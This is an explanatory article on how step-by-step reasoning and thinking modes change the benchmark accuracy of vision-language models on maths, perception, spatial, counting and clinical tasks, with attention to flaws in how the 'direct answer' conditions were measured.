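# How chain-of-thought reasoning changes the benchmark scores of vision-language models, and why some models cannot be tested without it

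## What is compared when a model is tested with and without step-by-step reasoning?

A vision-language model is a computer program that takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can ask it a question about a photograph, a chart or a geometry drawing. *From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes three parts that such models typically share. An encoder turns the image into numbers, a fusion module converts those numbers into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the reply one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

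Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many of the questions are multiple-choice, so the model receives an image, a question and a few lettered options, and has to pick one. Accuracy is the percentage of questions it gets right. Random guessing among five options would score about 20%, so a score near that level can mean no ability at all. Even with lettered options, marking takes some care because a model may give its choice in the middle of a paragraph. *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,130 questions, 706 of them multiple-choice, and used a second model, GPT-4o mini, to extract the final answer from each reply before comparing it with the correct one.

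A tester can ask a model for the answer alone or have it reason in writing first. Researchers call this reasoning chain-of-thought (CoT), and they call the text of one chain a reasoning trace. The same model often scores differently under the two conditions, and reasoning does not always raise the score.

### One question, answered two ways

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a geometry question that shows what changes when a model reasons step by step. Four angles, marked x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2, lie side by side on a straight line. The task is to find x, and options A to E are 90, 120, 144, 156 and 168. The model is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct.

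With reasoning, the model wrote that angles on a straight line sum to 180 degrees, which gives x/6 + x/4 + x/3 + x/2 = 180. It simplified this to 15x/12 = 180, found x = 144 and chose C, the correct option. When the prompt asked for a direct answer, the model wrote only E, which is wrong.

A language model chooses each token based on everything before it. In the direct run, the model had to choose the letter from the drawing and the question alone. In the CoT run, it had already written the value 144 and only had to match it to an option. Faulty reasoning also feeds into the answer, so it can make the answer worse. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4o a puzzle with five numbers in a hexagon and a sixth missing. Without reasoning, it correctly answered 3. With reasoning, it tried several sums, arrived at 6 and then gave 8 as its final answer.

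The two conditions can differ by as little as one sentence in the prompt. The CoT prompt of Jiang and colleagues begins "Please generate a step-by-step answer, include all your intermediate reasoning process" and requires the final answer at the end. Their direct prompt reads "Please directly provide the final answer without any other output." Jin and colleagues use "Please generate the answer directly" for the direct condition. For the CoT condition, they ask the model to "first think about the reasoning process as an internal monologue" and then answer. Their full prompts also require the answer in a box and the reasoning between two markers. For some tasks, the CoT version adds "Let's think step by step."

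Jin and colleagues write the two conditions as follows, where M is the model, I the image or images, q the question, p_c the CoT prompt and p_d the direct prompt:

- With reasoning: r, a = M(I, p_c, q)
- Direct: a = M(I, p_d, q)

The model receives the same image and question in both runs. It returns a reasoning trace r and an answer a in the run with step-by-step reasoning, and only an answer in the run without it.

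The CoT gain is accuracy with reasoning minus accuracy with a direct answer, in percentage points. Jiang and colleagues call this difference "stability" on perception questions, which mainly test what a model can recognise in an image, and "efficacy" on questions that need several steps of inference. The gain can be negative. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 83.44% with direct answers and 79.23% with CoT on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts. That is a gain of −4.21 percentage points, or a loss of about 5% relative to the direct score. Many papers write "%" for both percentage points and relative change, so readers have to check which one is meant.

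The gain is also a net figure. It is the share of questions that the model gets right only with reasoning, like the angles example, minus the share it gets right only without reasoning, like the hexagon example. A gain of zero may therefore mean that reasoning changed nothing, or that it corrected a tenth of the answers and made another tenth wrong.

### From prompts to trained reasoning

The technique began with text. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues put worked examples with written reasoning into the prompts of large language models, and Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" could draw out reasoning without any examples. *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the technique to images by training a model of under 1 billion parameters to write rationales for ScienceQA, a set of science questions.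 With text alone, writing the rationale before the answer cut accuracy from 81.63% to 69.32%. When asked about two magnets without being given the picture, a text-only version invented two facing south poles and concluded that the magnets would repel. Zhang and colleagues then added image features and split the work into two stages, first writing the rationale and then using it to answer, and accuracy rose to 85.31%. Developers have since moved to reasoning-tuned models, which they usually train by reinforcement learning to write a long trace before every answer. Early examples include OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

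### Four comparisons under one name

These models brought new ways to test "with and without reasoning". Papers now use that description, or similar ones, for at least four different experiments. The table shows what each experiment keeps constant. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| CoT prompt against direct prompt | Weights, image, question | The instruction, and with it the length and format of the reply |
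| Thinking mode on against off | Weights, image, question, usually the prompt | A built-in setting, and sometimes the sampling settings and the maximum length of output |
| Reasoning-tuned model against base model | Image, question, usually the model's size | The weights, the length of the reply, and often the prompt |
| Default reasoning against a forced answer | Weights, image, question | Whether a trace exists, and some text that the tester writes into the reply |

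The simplest of these experiments compares two prompts, and Jin and colleagues ran it on 14 ordinary models. It tests whether a user of a given model should ask for reasoning, but it relies on the model following the prompt.

A thinking mode is a setting that makes a model reason before it answers, and a hybrid model has both thinking and non-thinking modes in one set of weights. *CounterCount* (2026), a study of how models count, turned on the thinking mode of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 models without changing the prompt. This isolates the effect of the mode better than changing the prompt's wording does, although other conditions can still change with the mode. The thinking runs sampled tokens at random under each model's default settings, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The smaller Qwen3.5 model came without its own sampling settings, so it ran on more random ones than the larger model, which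 could explain part of any difference between their gains. Gemini 2.5 lets users set how many tokens it can use for thinking, as *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) describes, so "thinking on" covers a range of conditions.

The base model is the ordinary instruction-following model from which developers trained a reasoning model. Jin and colleagues, for example, compared QVQ-72B-Preview with Qwen2-VL-72B. The difference between two such models' scores reflects both the effect of writing a reasoning trace and everything else that the extra training changed. Jin and colleagues suspect that open reasoning models gain little overall because their developers trained them mostly on mathematics. If so, a lower score on another task could come from the training rather than from reasoning. Choosing which models to pair is also difficult. *Amplified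 Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) treats the thinking and non-thinking releases of Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and InternVL3.5 as matched pairs because the models in each pair share a family and a size. It separates out Nemotron Nano, a text model whose available partner is a "base" model in the different sense that it is not an instruction-following release.

The remaining experiment tests the reasoning-tuned model without its reasoning. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) did this with a prefill, text that a tester places at the start of the model's reply and that the model must continue. The prefill reads "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem." and then opens a box for the final answer, so the model can only fill in the answer. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics questions with images, the reasoning-tuned model MM-Eureka scored 67.9% with this prefill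 and 72.8% when it reasoned as usual, a gain of 4.9 points.

Caldarella and colleagues also tested the base models, from before reasoning training. The three scores divide the gap between a reasoning-tuned model and its base model into two parts. The gap between the reasoning-tuned model with and without its trace is roughly the effect of writing the reasoning, and the gap between that model without its trace and the base model is roughly the effect of the training. The split is approximate because a reasoning-tuned model is seldom given an empty trace in normal use and may answer worse than it could when given one.

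A single study can mix different kinds of comparison. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested seven vision-language models, including Gemma-4, whose thinking mode the researchers turned on and off. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL has no such switch, so they took its direct answers from a separate Instruct model with different weights. For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, they used the lowest thinking level as a stand-in for direct answering. A gain for Gemma-4 therefore reflects a change of mode, whereas a gain for Qwen3-VL also includes the effect of any other differences between the two models.

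### Why the wording of the prompt does not settle the matter

A model may reason step by step even when it is prompted to answer directly. Jiang and colleagues read the outputs of the models they tested and found that five of them (Mulberry, LLaVA-CoT, Virgo, QVQ and Kimi k1.5) wrote long rationales after a prompt that asked for only the final answer. They marked those models' gains as unreliable because a gain is the difference between two scores, and both scores came from replies with reasoning.

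Jiang and colleagues could see the problem because the rationales were in the replies, but some providers hide them. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models*, the company's reasoning models produce tokens that customers cannot see through the API, although these tokens take up space in the context window and are billed. A one-letter reply may therefore follow a long hidden trace. OpenAI provides a separate setting for how much a model reasons, but only some models allow it to be set to "none". A tester who changes the prompt but not this setting may be comparing two reasoned answers, in which case the measured gain would be near zero even if reasoning helped a great deal.

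Turning a thinking mode off does not guarantee a direct answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested text questions under six combinations of thinking setting, prompt and prefill. With thinking off and no added instruction, 45.57% of replies to multiple-choice questions still contained an explicit inference step. Adding an instruction to answer without reasoning reduced this to 5.39%. Adding "Think step by step" often brought back visible reasoning, even with thinking off. Because the setting and the prompt have separate effects, a paper needs to report both.

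The measured gain from CoT can depend heavily on whether the model reasons in its direct answers. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that 16 of them did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer. They then measured direct answers in two ways. For requested answers, they prompted the model for the answer alone. For forced answers, they used a prefill that opened the answer box and let the model add at most 16 tokens. On 398 mathematics questions, the commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from CoT over its requested answers and 16.0 points over its forced ones. Most of the difference came from the 79% of requested answers that ran past 16 tokens.

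These tests were text-only, so the sizes may not carry over to images, but the word "direct" is just as ambiguous there. Both figures are valid, and Ariel and colleagues point out that a team planning to deploy a model by asking it for the final answer should measure the gain against that request. Comparing against the forced answer comes closer to measuring the effect of written reasoning itself, although starting a reply and cutting it short can also change how some models answer.

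Counting tokens is a more dependable way to check whether a model reasoned step by step than reading the prompt, provided the count includes hidden tokens. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* reports such a check for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which produced no thinking tokens at its lowest thinking level.

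## On which tasks does step-by-step reasoning raise scores, and on which does it lower them?

In most comparisons, step-by-step reasoning raises scores on questions that need calculation or inference. By a common rule of thumb, it also lowers scores when the model only has to look carefully at an image. This second pattern fits models from 2024 and early 2025 better than the newest ones, and it depends on which tasks a researcher counts as perception.

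### College exam questions

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares the two prompts on models from 2024. Its questions come from MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with images in 30 subjects. Yue, Zheng and colleagues removed questions that language models could answer without the image, and experts raised the number of answer options from four to ten. This left 1,730 questions, each in two formats. The standard format gives the model the question as text alongside the image. The vision format puts the whole question inside a screenshot or photograph, so the model has to read it there.

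Reasoning helped most of the models, but by very different amounts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 12.3 points in the standard format, rising from 42.7% to 55.0%. The open model LLaVA-OneVision-72B barely changed, while another open model, VILA-1.5-40B, scored much lower with reasoning. Yue and colleagues suspect that VILA followed instructions poorly and failed to keep to the required answer format. If so, part of its drop has little to do with reasoning. Their main results table lists only the higher of each model's two scores, so these differences appear in a separate analysis.

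The effect of step-by-step reasoning also varied by discipline. OpenAI's GPT-4o gained 14.49 points in technology and engineering, 8.22 in science and only 1.58 in art and design. With the same prompt, LLaVA-OneVision-72B gained 2.33 points in technology and engineering and lost 17.12 in art and design, although its overall score changed little. Yue and colleagues conclude that reasoning suits structured problems better than questions of subjective interpretation. Both models' results fit that conclusion, but the models differed in how much their scores changed and, in art and design, in whether they rose or fell.

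### Twelve tasks side by side

Exam questions usually require both perception and reasoning. Jin and colleagues tried to separate the two by choosing six perception tasks and six reasoning tasks, most with 200 questions each. The table gives the average gain from a CoT prompt across the ordinary models they tested.

| Task | Category | Questions | Average CoT gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Reasoning | 200 | +6.1 |
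| Questions about several images | Reasoning | 200 | +4.9 |
| Science | Reasoning | 200 | +2.9 |
| Logic puzzles | Reasoning | 200 | +1.9 |
| Hallucination (claims that the image does not support) | Perception | 500 | +1.1 |
| Reading text in images | Perception | 400 | +0.8 |
| Spatial questions | Reasoning | 200 | +0.6 |
| General tests of mixed abilities | Perception | 600 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic puzzles | Reasoning | 200 | +0.2 |
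| Everyday knowledge | Perception | 200 | −3.3 |
| Visual grounding (locating an object) | Perception | 300 | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | Perception | 200 | −4.8 |

The four largest gains are all on reasoning tasks, and the three losses are all on perception tasks. The unweighted average change is +2.8 points for the reasoning tasks and −1.7 for the perception tasks. Between the extremes, the categories predict very little. Scores on five tasks change by about a point or less, and three of those are perception tasks. On a 200-question task, one question is worth half a point, so the smallest gains may not reflect a real effect. The averages for logic and algorithmic puzzles also combine gains in larger models with losses in smaller ones.

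Jin and colleagues say mathematics scores rise because most of the work is in text once the model has understood the figure. The angles problem described earlier is an example. Questions about several images seem to benefit for a related reason. The models tend to describe each image in words and then compare the descriptions, which is easier than working from all the images at once.

Step-by-step reasoning lowered scores on the counting task and the knowledge questions. In the counting task, the model must count the items in a computer-generated scene of vehicles. In one example with nine objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed only seven, one by one, and answered 7. The knowledge questions mostly require the model to recognise something and recall a fact, such as which of four famous men played the sport in a photograph. Once a model has recognised tennis and recalled who John McEnroe is, few steps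 remain. Jin and colleagues suggest that extra steps are unnecessary for such tasks and may distract the model.

The 4.6-point loss on visual grounding is weaker evidence, because part of it could come from the format of the answer. The model has to return the coordinates of a box around an object, given a description such as "man in back". Both published prompts also tell the model to answer with the letter of an option, although there are no options. A model may resolve this contradiction differently when it reasons first.

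### Perception and reasoning in one benchmark

Jiang and colleagues divided a single benchmark the same way, into 293 perception questions and 837 reasoning questions. Excluding the five models that did not follow the direct prompt leaves nine usable comparisons.

| Model | CoT gain on perception (points) | CoT gain on reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.0 | +5.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | −6.5 | +2.4 |
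| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | −2.0 | +2.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | −6.8 | +0.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | −4.8 | −2.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −3.8 | −3.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | −3.1 | −4.8 |

Seven of the nine models lost accuracy on perception questions, and the average change was −3.0 points. On reasoning questions, five gained and four lost, for an average change of +0.1 points. For these models, the harm to perception is much clearer than the help with reasoning. The reasoning questions were also far harder. When answering directly, the models scored between 19.4% and 36.2% on them, compared with 49.8% to 75.4% on perception. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped little because the models could solve few of these problems in the first place.

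Jiang and colleagues sorted the questions partly by whether CoT helped, which complicates the result. They first had GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B answer with both prompts. If CoT did better on a subcategory, they took that as a sign that the subcategory mainly tested reasoning. If CoT did the same or worse, they took the subcategory to test either perception or reasoning beyond the models' ability. Experts then reviewed each question and decided its label.

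The benchmark's measure of whether CoT helps with perception is partly circular, because subcategories on which CoT failed to help were more likely to be classified as perception. This sorting cannot explain everything, since Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the two models used to guide it, lost more on reasoning questions than on perception questions. But it does make the average loss of 3.0 points a poor estimate of CoT's effect on perception questions chosen without looking at CoT results.

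### Medical scans and news photographs

*Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* switched the thinking modes of Seed1.5-VL and Gemini-2.5-Flash on and off, whereas the studies discussed so far changed the prompt. The models did four tasks with radiology images: answering 1,192 yes/no questions, answering 1,053 questions in short free text, naming the medical concepts in 2,000 images, and writing captions for those same images.

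Thinking changed scores little on either set of questions. Gemini's score on the free-text questions fell by 1.28% relative to its score without thinking. When the researchers divided these questions into 11 types, such as the position of a lesion or the organ shown, each model did better with thinking on only four of them. The gains were somewhat clearer for naming concepts and writing captions, and the researchers concluded that thinking becomes useful as tasks grow more complex.

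That conclusion doesn't fit the rule of thumb well. The two "complex" tasks involve no calculation. The model has to identify the type of scan, the body part and any abnormality, then describe them in a short caption, which mostly takes perception and medical knowledge. The evidence for a gain is also weak. A language model graded the captions from 0 to 3, and its grades matched those of medical imaging professionals in 70% of cases. Seed1.5-VL also did very little reasoning about its captions, averaging about 142 thinking tokens even after the researchers told it to think carefully.

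Thinking also made the answers less repeatable. Each model answered the yes/no questions three times. With thinking on, the rate at which all three answers agreed fell by 8.8% for Gemini and by 0.84% for Seed1.5-VL. A hospital might reasonably prefer the non-thinking mode for that reason alone, since it would give up so little accuracy.

*HumaniBench* (Raza, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer exception to the rule that reasoning first lowers scores on perception tasks. It tested 15 models on roughly 32,000 questions about news photographs of people. Its largest English-language task, scene understanding, has about 13,600 questions, such as "What activity is taking place?", which the models answer in free text. This sounds like a perception task, but nearly all the models scored 2 to 4 points higher on it when they reasoned first.

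The type of question may explain the gain. Another example from Raza and colleagues is "Who appears to be leading the group?" To answer it, the model has to notice where people stand and which way they face, and then infer who leads, so it has useful intermediate observations to write down. The abstract of *HumaniBench* reports larger gains of 8–12%, but these apply to several of the human-centred qualities that the benchmark measures, and they combine the effects of CoT prompts and of spending more computation on each answer.

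### More and less thinking in the newest models

Many of the newest models let users choose how much the model reasons, so researchers can compare its results with a little reasoning and with a lot. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its November 2026 benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, 316 with images and 228 with only text. In one image question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The text questions include sorting lists, editing strings of letters and following awkward instructions.

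The scoring is unusually strict. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model answers each variant six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Kelly and colleagues multiply the chances for the four variants to get the family's score. A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers right therefore scores one third for that family, because the variant with the wrong answer contributes C(5,4)/C(6,4) = 5/15 and the other three each contribute 1.

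The strict score shows how reliable a model is, but it magnifies differences. From low to high effort, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon improved by 4.7 points on single answers, from 90.9% to 95.6% correct, while its strict score rose 17.4 points, from 63.1% to 80.5%. The strict gains are useful for comparing kinds of tasks within this benchmark, but their size can't be compared with that of the gains Jin and colleagues measured.

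The table shows six of the models' strict scores at low effort and at the highest effort tested. The token counts come from the providers, who count differently, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Average thinking tokens | Mathematical and algorithmic tasks (%) | Vision tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 → 204 | 57.2 → 98.3 | 83.7 → 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 → 6,616 | 55.1 → 97.5 | 66.8 → 69.9 |
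| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 → 1,838 | 47.8 → 87.0 | 66.9 → 66.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 125 → 2,951 | 77.7 → 83.3 | 58.3 → 62.4 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 601 → 13,775 | 85.5 → 93.3 | 62.1 → 47.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 752 → 13,351 | 21.1 → 70.3 | 5.4 → 26.1 |

Across all 18 models, step-by-step reasoning raised scores by an average of about 23 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, which are mostly text, about 18 points on general reasoning and language tasks, and about 4 points on vision tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon gained 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks and 3.1 points on vision. Most models could have gained far more on vision before reaching the maximum score, so a ceiling effect does not explain the small gains there.

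On vision tasks, the average gain was 5.7 points for reading text, 5.0 for charts, 4.9 for identifying colours, 2.0 for following arrows and pointers and 1.9 for counting. The smaller and older Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead lost 4.2 points on the chart benchmark ChartQA, but that comparison changed the prompt, while the averages compare different amounts of thinking.

The effect of high effort on vision scores varied by model, which the averages don't show. Ten of the 18 models scored higher and eight scored lower. Most of the losses were small enough to be noise, but Gemini 4 Hydrogen lost 14.2 points while using more than 20 times as many thinking tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each gained about 20 points.

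Models still do some thinking at low effort, so most of these figures do not show how they score without it. Three Google models come closer, because each has a setting at which it reports no thinking tokens. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored below 5% on vision at every setting, which is too low to show much. For Gemini 4 Argon, going from no thinking to high effort raised the mathematical score by 39.2 points and left the vision score unchanged. Gemini 3.6 Flash's vision score doubled from 14.9% with no thinking to 30.5% at low effort, but was 29.2% at high effort, which used more than three times as much thinking as low effort. Comparing only low and high effort would therefore wrongly suggest that thinking does not affect this model's vision score.

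Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so their benchmark is not a fair sample of everyday questions. The gains describe tasks that recent models are known to sometimes get wrong. Their error analysis suggests why reasoning adds so little to vision, since they attribute 73% of wrong answers to misreading the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual judgements, reports a similar pattern in 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models. It attributes 53% to perception, 41% to wrong inferences about things the image does not show, and only 5% to faulty logic, so better logic could correct few of them.

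### Results that fit the rule badly

The studies disagree most about counting. CoT prompts lowered the scores of Jin and colleagues' models by 4.8 points on average, while greater effort raised the newer models' scores by 1.9 points on a stricter measure. Jin and colleagues also found an exception to their own results when they compared reasoning-tuned models with their base models. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking scored 8.5 points higher than Gemini-2.0-Flash on counting and 10.5 points higher on knowledge questions, two of the three tasks on which CoT prompts had lowered the average. It scored 8.3 points lower on spatial questions, which Jin and colleagues class as reasoning.

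Training may explain part of those differences. On average, five open reasoning-tuned models in the same comparison scored between 2.3 points below and 1.6 points above their base models, so a reasoning trace alone does not bring gains like Gemini's. But the comparison does show that reasoning before the answer does not always make a model count worse.

"Counting" also covers several different jobs. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) introduces BedBench, a benchmark of computer-generated objects and scenes. Many of its tasks use objects built from 10 to 15 coloured cubes, which the model sees from two opposite sides. The researchers tested 12 open models with thinking on and off, running each condition five times. They found these average changes:

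- Counting the different colours in an object rose by 13.9 points.
- Deciding whether an object fits in a given container rose by 13.8 points.
- Counting the cubes in an object became less accurate.
- Giving the exact number of cubes of every colour stayed near zero, moving from 0.7% to 1.0%.

In thinking mode, the same models, looking at the same kind of object, improved at a counting task involving colours and got worse at one involving cubes. But the researchers changed the prompt along with the mode. The thinking runs had instructions that broke each task into steps, while the non-thinking runs had short prompts without them. The gains therefore can't be credited to thinking mode alone. The change in prompts also doesn't explain why the combination helped on one task and hurt on the other.

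Step-by-step reasoning can also lower scores on tasks where it would be expected to help. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests language models on text puzzles about individual characters, such as finding the longest string. With one worked example in the prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% with thinking off and 81.9% with it on, while Google's Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way. *SyntaxBench* attributes such losses to reasoning traces, which make the answer format more variable and so lower scores on tasks the model can already do. By contrast, Kelly and colleagues found an average gain of 26.0 points on reordering and editing sequences, though they tested different models and used scoring that penalizes every error.

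*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* suggests that the effect of reasoning depends on whether a task has intermediate steps that a model can write out in words. A model can list the colours it sees and count them, or write down an object's dimensions and compare them with the container's. It can also describe several images in turn, or note the clues that suggest who is leading a group. The exact edges of a box around a pink shirt are much harder to work out in words. This distinction explains the results better than one between calculation and perception, because reasoning also helped with some tasks that look like perception.

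Step-by-step reasoning does little to raise scores when the model misreads the image at each step. Counting the cubes of each colour in an object divides easily into steps, yet scores on that task stayed near zero with thinking. The 12 open models gave the right number for only 32.5% of the colours present in an object, and every coloured object has at least four colours. If each count were right independently with that probability, all four would be right about 1.1% of the time (0.325⁴ ≈ 0.011). Asking about each colour in a separate question hardly changed the share of correct counts (33.2%), because the models could not reliably count even one colour.

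## Does step-by-step reasoning help with questions about space and position?

Ordinary open models usually score a few points lower on spatial questions when they reason before answering. Results for reasoning-tuned and commercial models are mixed, and some published figures for them probably compare two runs in which the model reasoned.

A spatial question may ask which of two objects is nearer the camera, what stands to the left of a person, or how a room looks from another corner. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 13 multiple-choice spatial benchmarks. Seven of these mostly cover two-dimensional relations within single images, and the other six involve depth, several views or motion.

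### The cost of a CoT prompt

The researchers' base (non-CoT) prompt tells the model that it is a spatial-reasoning assistant and that "The user asks a question, and the Assistant solves it." The CoT prompt also instructs the model to write out its thinking process and then its answer, each between its own markers. Both runs used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. A small language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, then matched each reply to one of the answer options. When the researchers rescored one model's replies with GPT-4o, the two scorers agreed almost perfectly.

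Averaged over the 13 benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.68% with the base prompt and 59.68% with the CoT prompt. Kancheti and colleagues report that CoT lowered scores by 3% on average. In their detailed results, the seven ordinary open models lost an average of 2.5 points, with losses ranging from 0.6 to 4.5. But one of the seven, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, scored about as well as random guessing with either prompt, and InternVL3-8B did only slightly better. Without those two, the average loss is just over 3 points.

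The table shows the CoT gain on each benchmark in percentage points, ordered by the average for the seven open models.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Seven open models | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DSRBench | Location and orientation in 3D | −0.3 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
| CV-Bench2D | Relations, counting, size | −0.9 | −1.3 | +3.1 |
| SAT-Real | Motion and viewpoint | −1.2 | −3.9 | +4.3 |
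| OmniSpatial | Relations, motion, viewpoint | −1.4 | −4.8 | −0.7 |
| BLINK | Depth, relations, counting | −1.5 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| SpatialBench | Relations, location, size | −1.5 | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| MMVP | Relations and location | −2.1 | −3.3 | 0.0 |
| VSR | Relations and orientation | −2.5 | −3.6 | +3.5 |
| RealWorldQA | Relations and location | −3.4 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| MMSI-Bench | Several images, motion | −4.2 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
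| CV-Bench3D | Depth and 3D relations | −4.4 | −7.7 | +1.0 |
| MindCube | Several views of one scene | −4.6 | −4.3 | −3.7 |
| V*Bench | Attributes and relations of objects | −4.6 | −2.8 | +3.7 |

The CoT prompt raised the score in 21 of the 91 pairings of an open model with a benchmark. On 3DSRBench, all three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL gained between 1.3 and 1.9 points, and LLaVA-OneVision-72B gained slightly. The average change on that benchmark is negative mainly because both InternVL models lost more than 3 points. GPT-4o gained on seven benchmarks and lost on five.

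Some of the largest losses may have little to do with spatial ability. InternVL3.5-38B's score on MMSI-Bench fell from 30.6% to 12.7%, which is about half the next-lowest score in that comparison. The scoring model gives no credit for a reply without a clear choice, so undecided or unfinished replies could explain much of the drop. MMSI-Bench and MindCube together account for more than half of InternVL3.5-38B's average loss.

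### Reasoning-tuned models and their base model

Eight of the 17 models were tuned for reasoning from the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Kancheti and colleagues used the CoT prompts from these models' own training because those gave the best results. The table lists the eight models and their base model together, in order of CoT score.

| Model | CoT prompt (%) | Base prompt (%) | CoT gain (points) |
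|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-G1 | 63.26 | 62.85 | +0.41 |
| ThinkLite | 62.61 | 62.74 | −0.13 |
| GThinker | 62.52 | 39.38 | +23.14 |
| TreeVGR | 61.11 | 62.60 | −1.49 |
| VL-Rethinker | 60.99 | 62.18 | −1.19 |
| ViGoRL | 60.68 | 62.52 | −1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base model) | 59.68 | 62.68 | −3.00 |
| Vision-R1 | 58.86 | 59.60 | −0.74 |
| R1-Onevision | 46.88 | 47.84 | −0.96 |

Six of the eight reasoning-tuned models did better with the base prompt than with the chain-of-thought prompt, by about 1 point on average. GThinker scored much higher with the chain-of-thought prompt because it often produced no usable answer with the base prompt.

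Seven of the eight reasoning-tuned models also scored lower with CoT than their base model did with the base prompt (62.68%), though two of them trailed by less than 0.2 points. This comparison is fair for someone choosing a model, who would have done about as well with the base model and the base prompt. Vision-G1, the only model to beat the base model, also scored highest when the researchers replaced every image with a grey one, so its lead may come partly from good guessing.

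When all the models were given CoT prompts, six of the eight with extra training beat the base model, by 1.0 to 3.6 points. The count is therefore not evidence that the extra training made models worse at reasoning about space. The training seems to have removed much of the drop in scores caused by reasoning, without making reasoning clearly helpful.

### Did the models stop reasoning under the base prompt?

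Kancheti and colleagues describe the base prompt as having a direct-answer format, but its published wording only adds a request to select an option's letter and text after the question. Unlike the direct prompt of Jiang and colleagues, it includes no instruction to skip the reasoning. Kancheti and colleagues also do not report reply lengths for the base-prompt runs, which would have shown how often models reasoned anyway. This is a modest problem for ordinary models, since some unprompted reasoning in the base condition would more likely shrink a measured loss from step-by-step prompting than create one.

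It matters much more for the reasoning-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. This model scored 65.43% with the CoT prompt and 66.07% with the base prompt, which the researchers count as another case of CoT doing harm. In *Disabling reasoning of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking per request*, a thread on the forum for the vLLM inference software, a user reports being unable to stop the model from reasoning. The forum's automated reply attributes this to the model's chat template, the fixed text wrapped around each message, which always includes the marker that opens the model's thinking. A forum thread is weak evidence, but the study also ran its models on vLLM, and the base prompt would not remove that marker. Both scores therefore probably come from replies with a reasoning trace. If so, the 0.64-point gap measures only the effect of the prompt's wording.

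That gap also comes almost entirely from one benchmark. The model scored 7.6 points lower on BLINK with the CoT prompt, while the average difference on the other 12 benchmarks was 0.06 points. Across all 13, the model scored higher with CoT on five, lower on seven, and the same on one.

CoT changed the scores of OpenAI's models only slightly, raising some and lowering others. GPT-4o rose from 65.05% without CoT to 65.55% with it, GPT-4.1-mini gained 0.39 points, and GPT-5-mini gained 0.08. GPT-5 fell from 69.65% to 69.00%, and GPT-5-nano lost 1.23 points.

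Kancheti and colleagues do not report GPT-5's effort setting. According to *ReasoningEffort type*, a page in Microsoft's developer documentation, all models before GPT-5.1 default to medium effort and do not support "none". GPT-5 and its two smaller versions could therefore reason without showing it under both prompts, so their gains show only what happened when the prompt also asked for visible reasoning. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini are more informative because these models are not reasoning-tuned. Both scored slightly higher with CoT.

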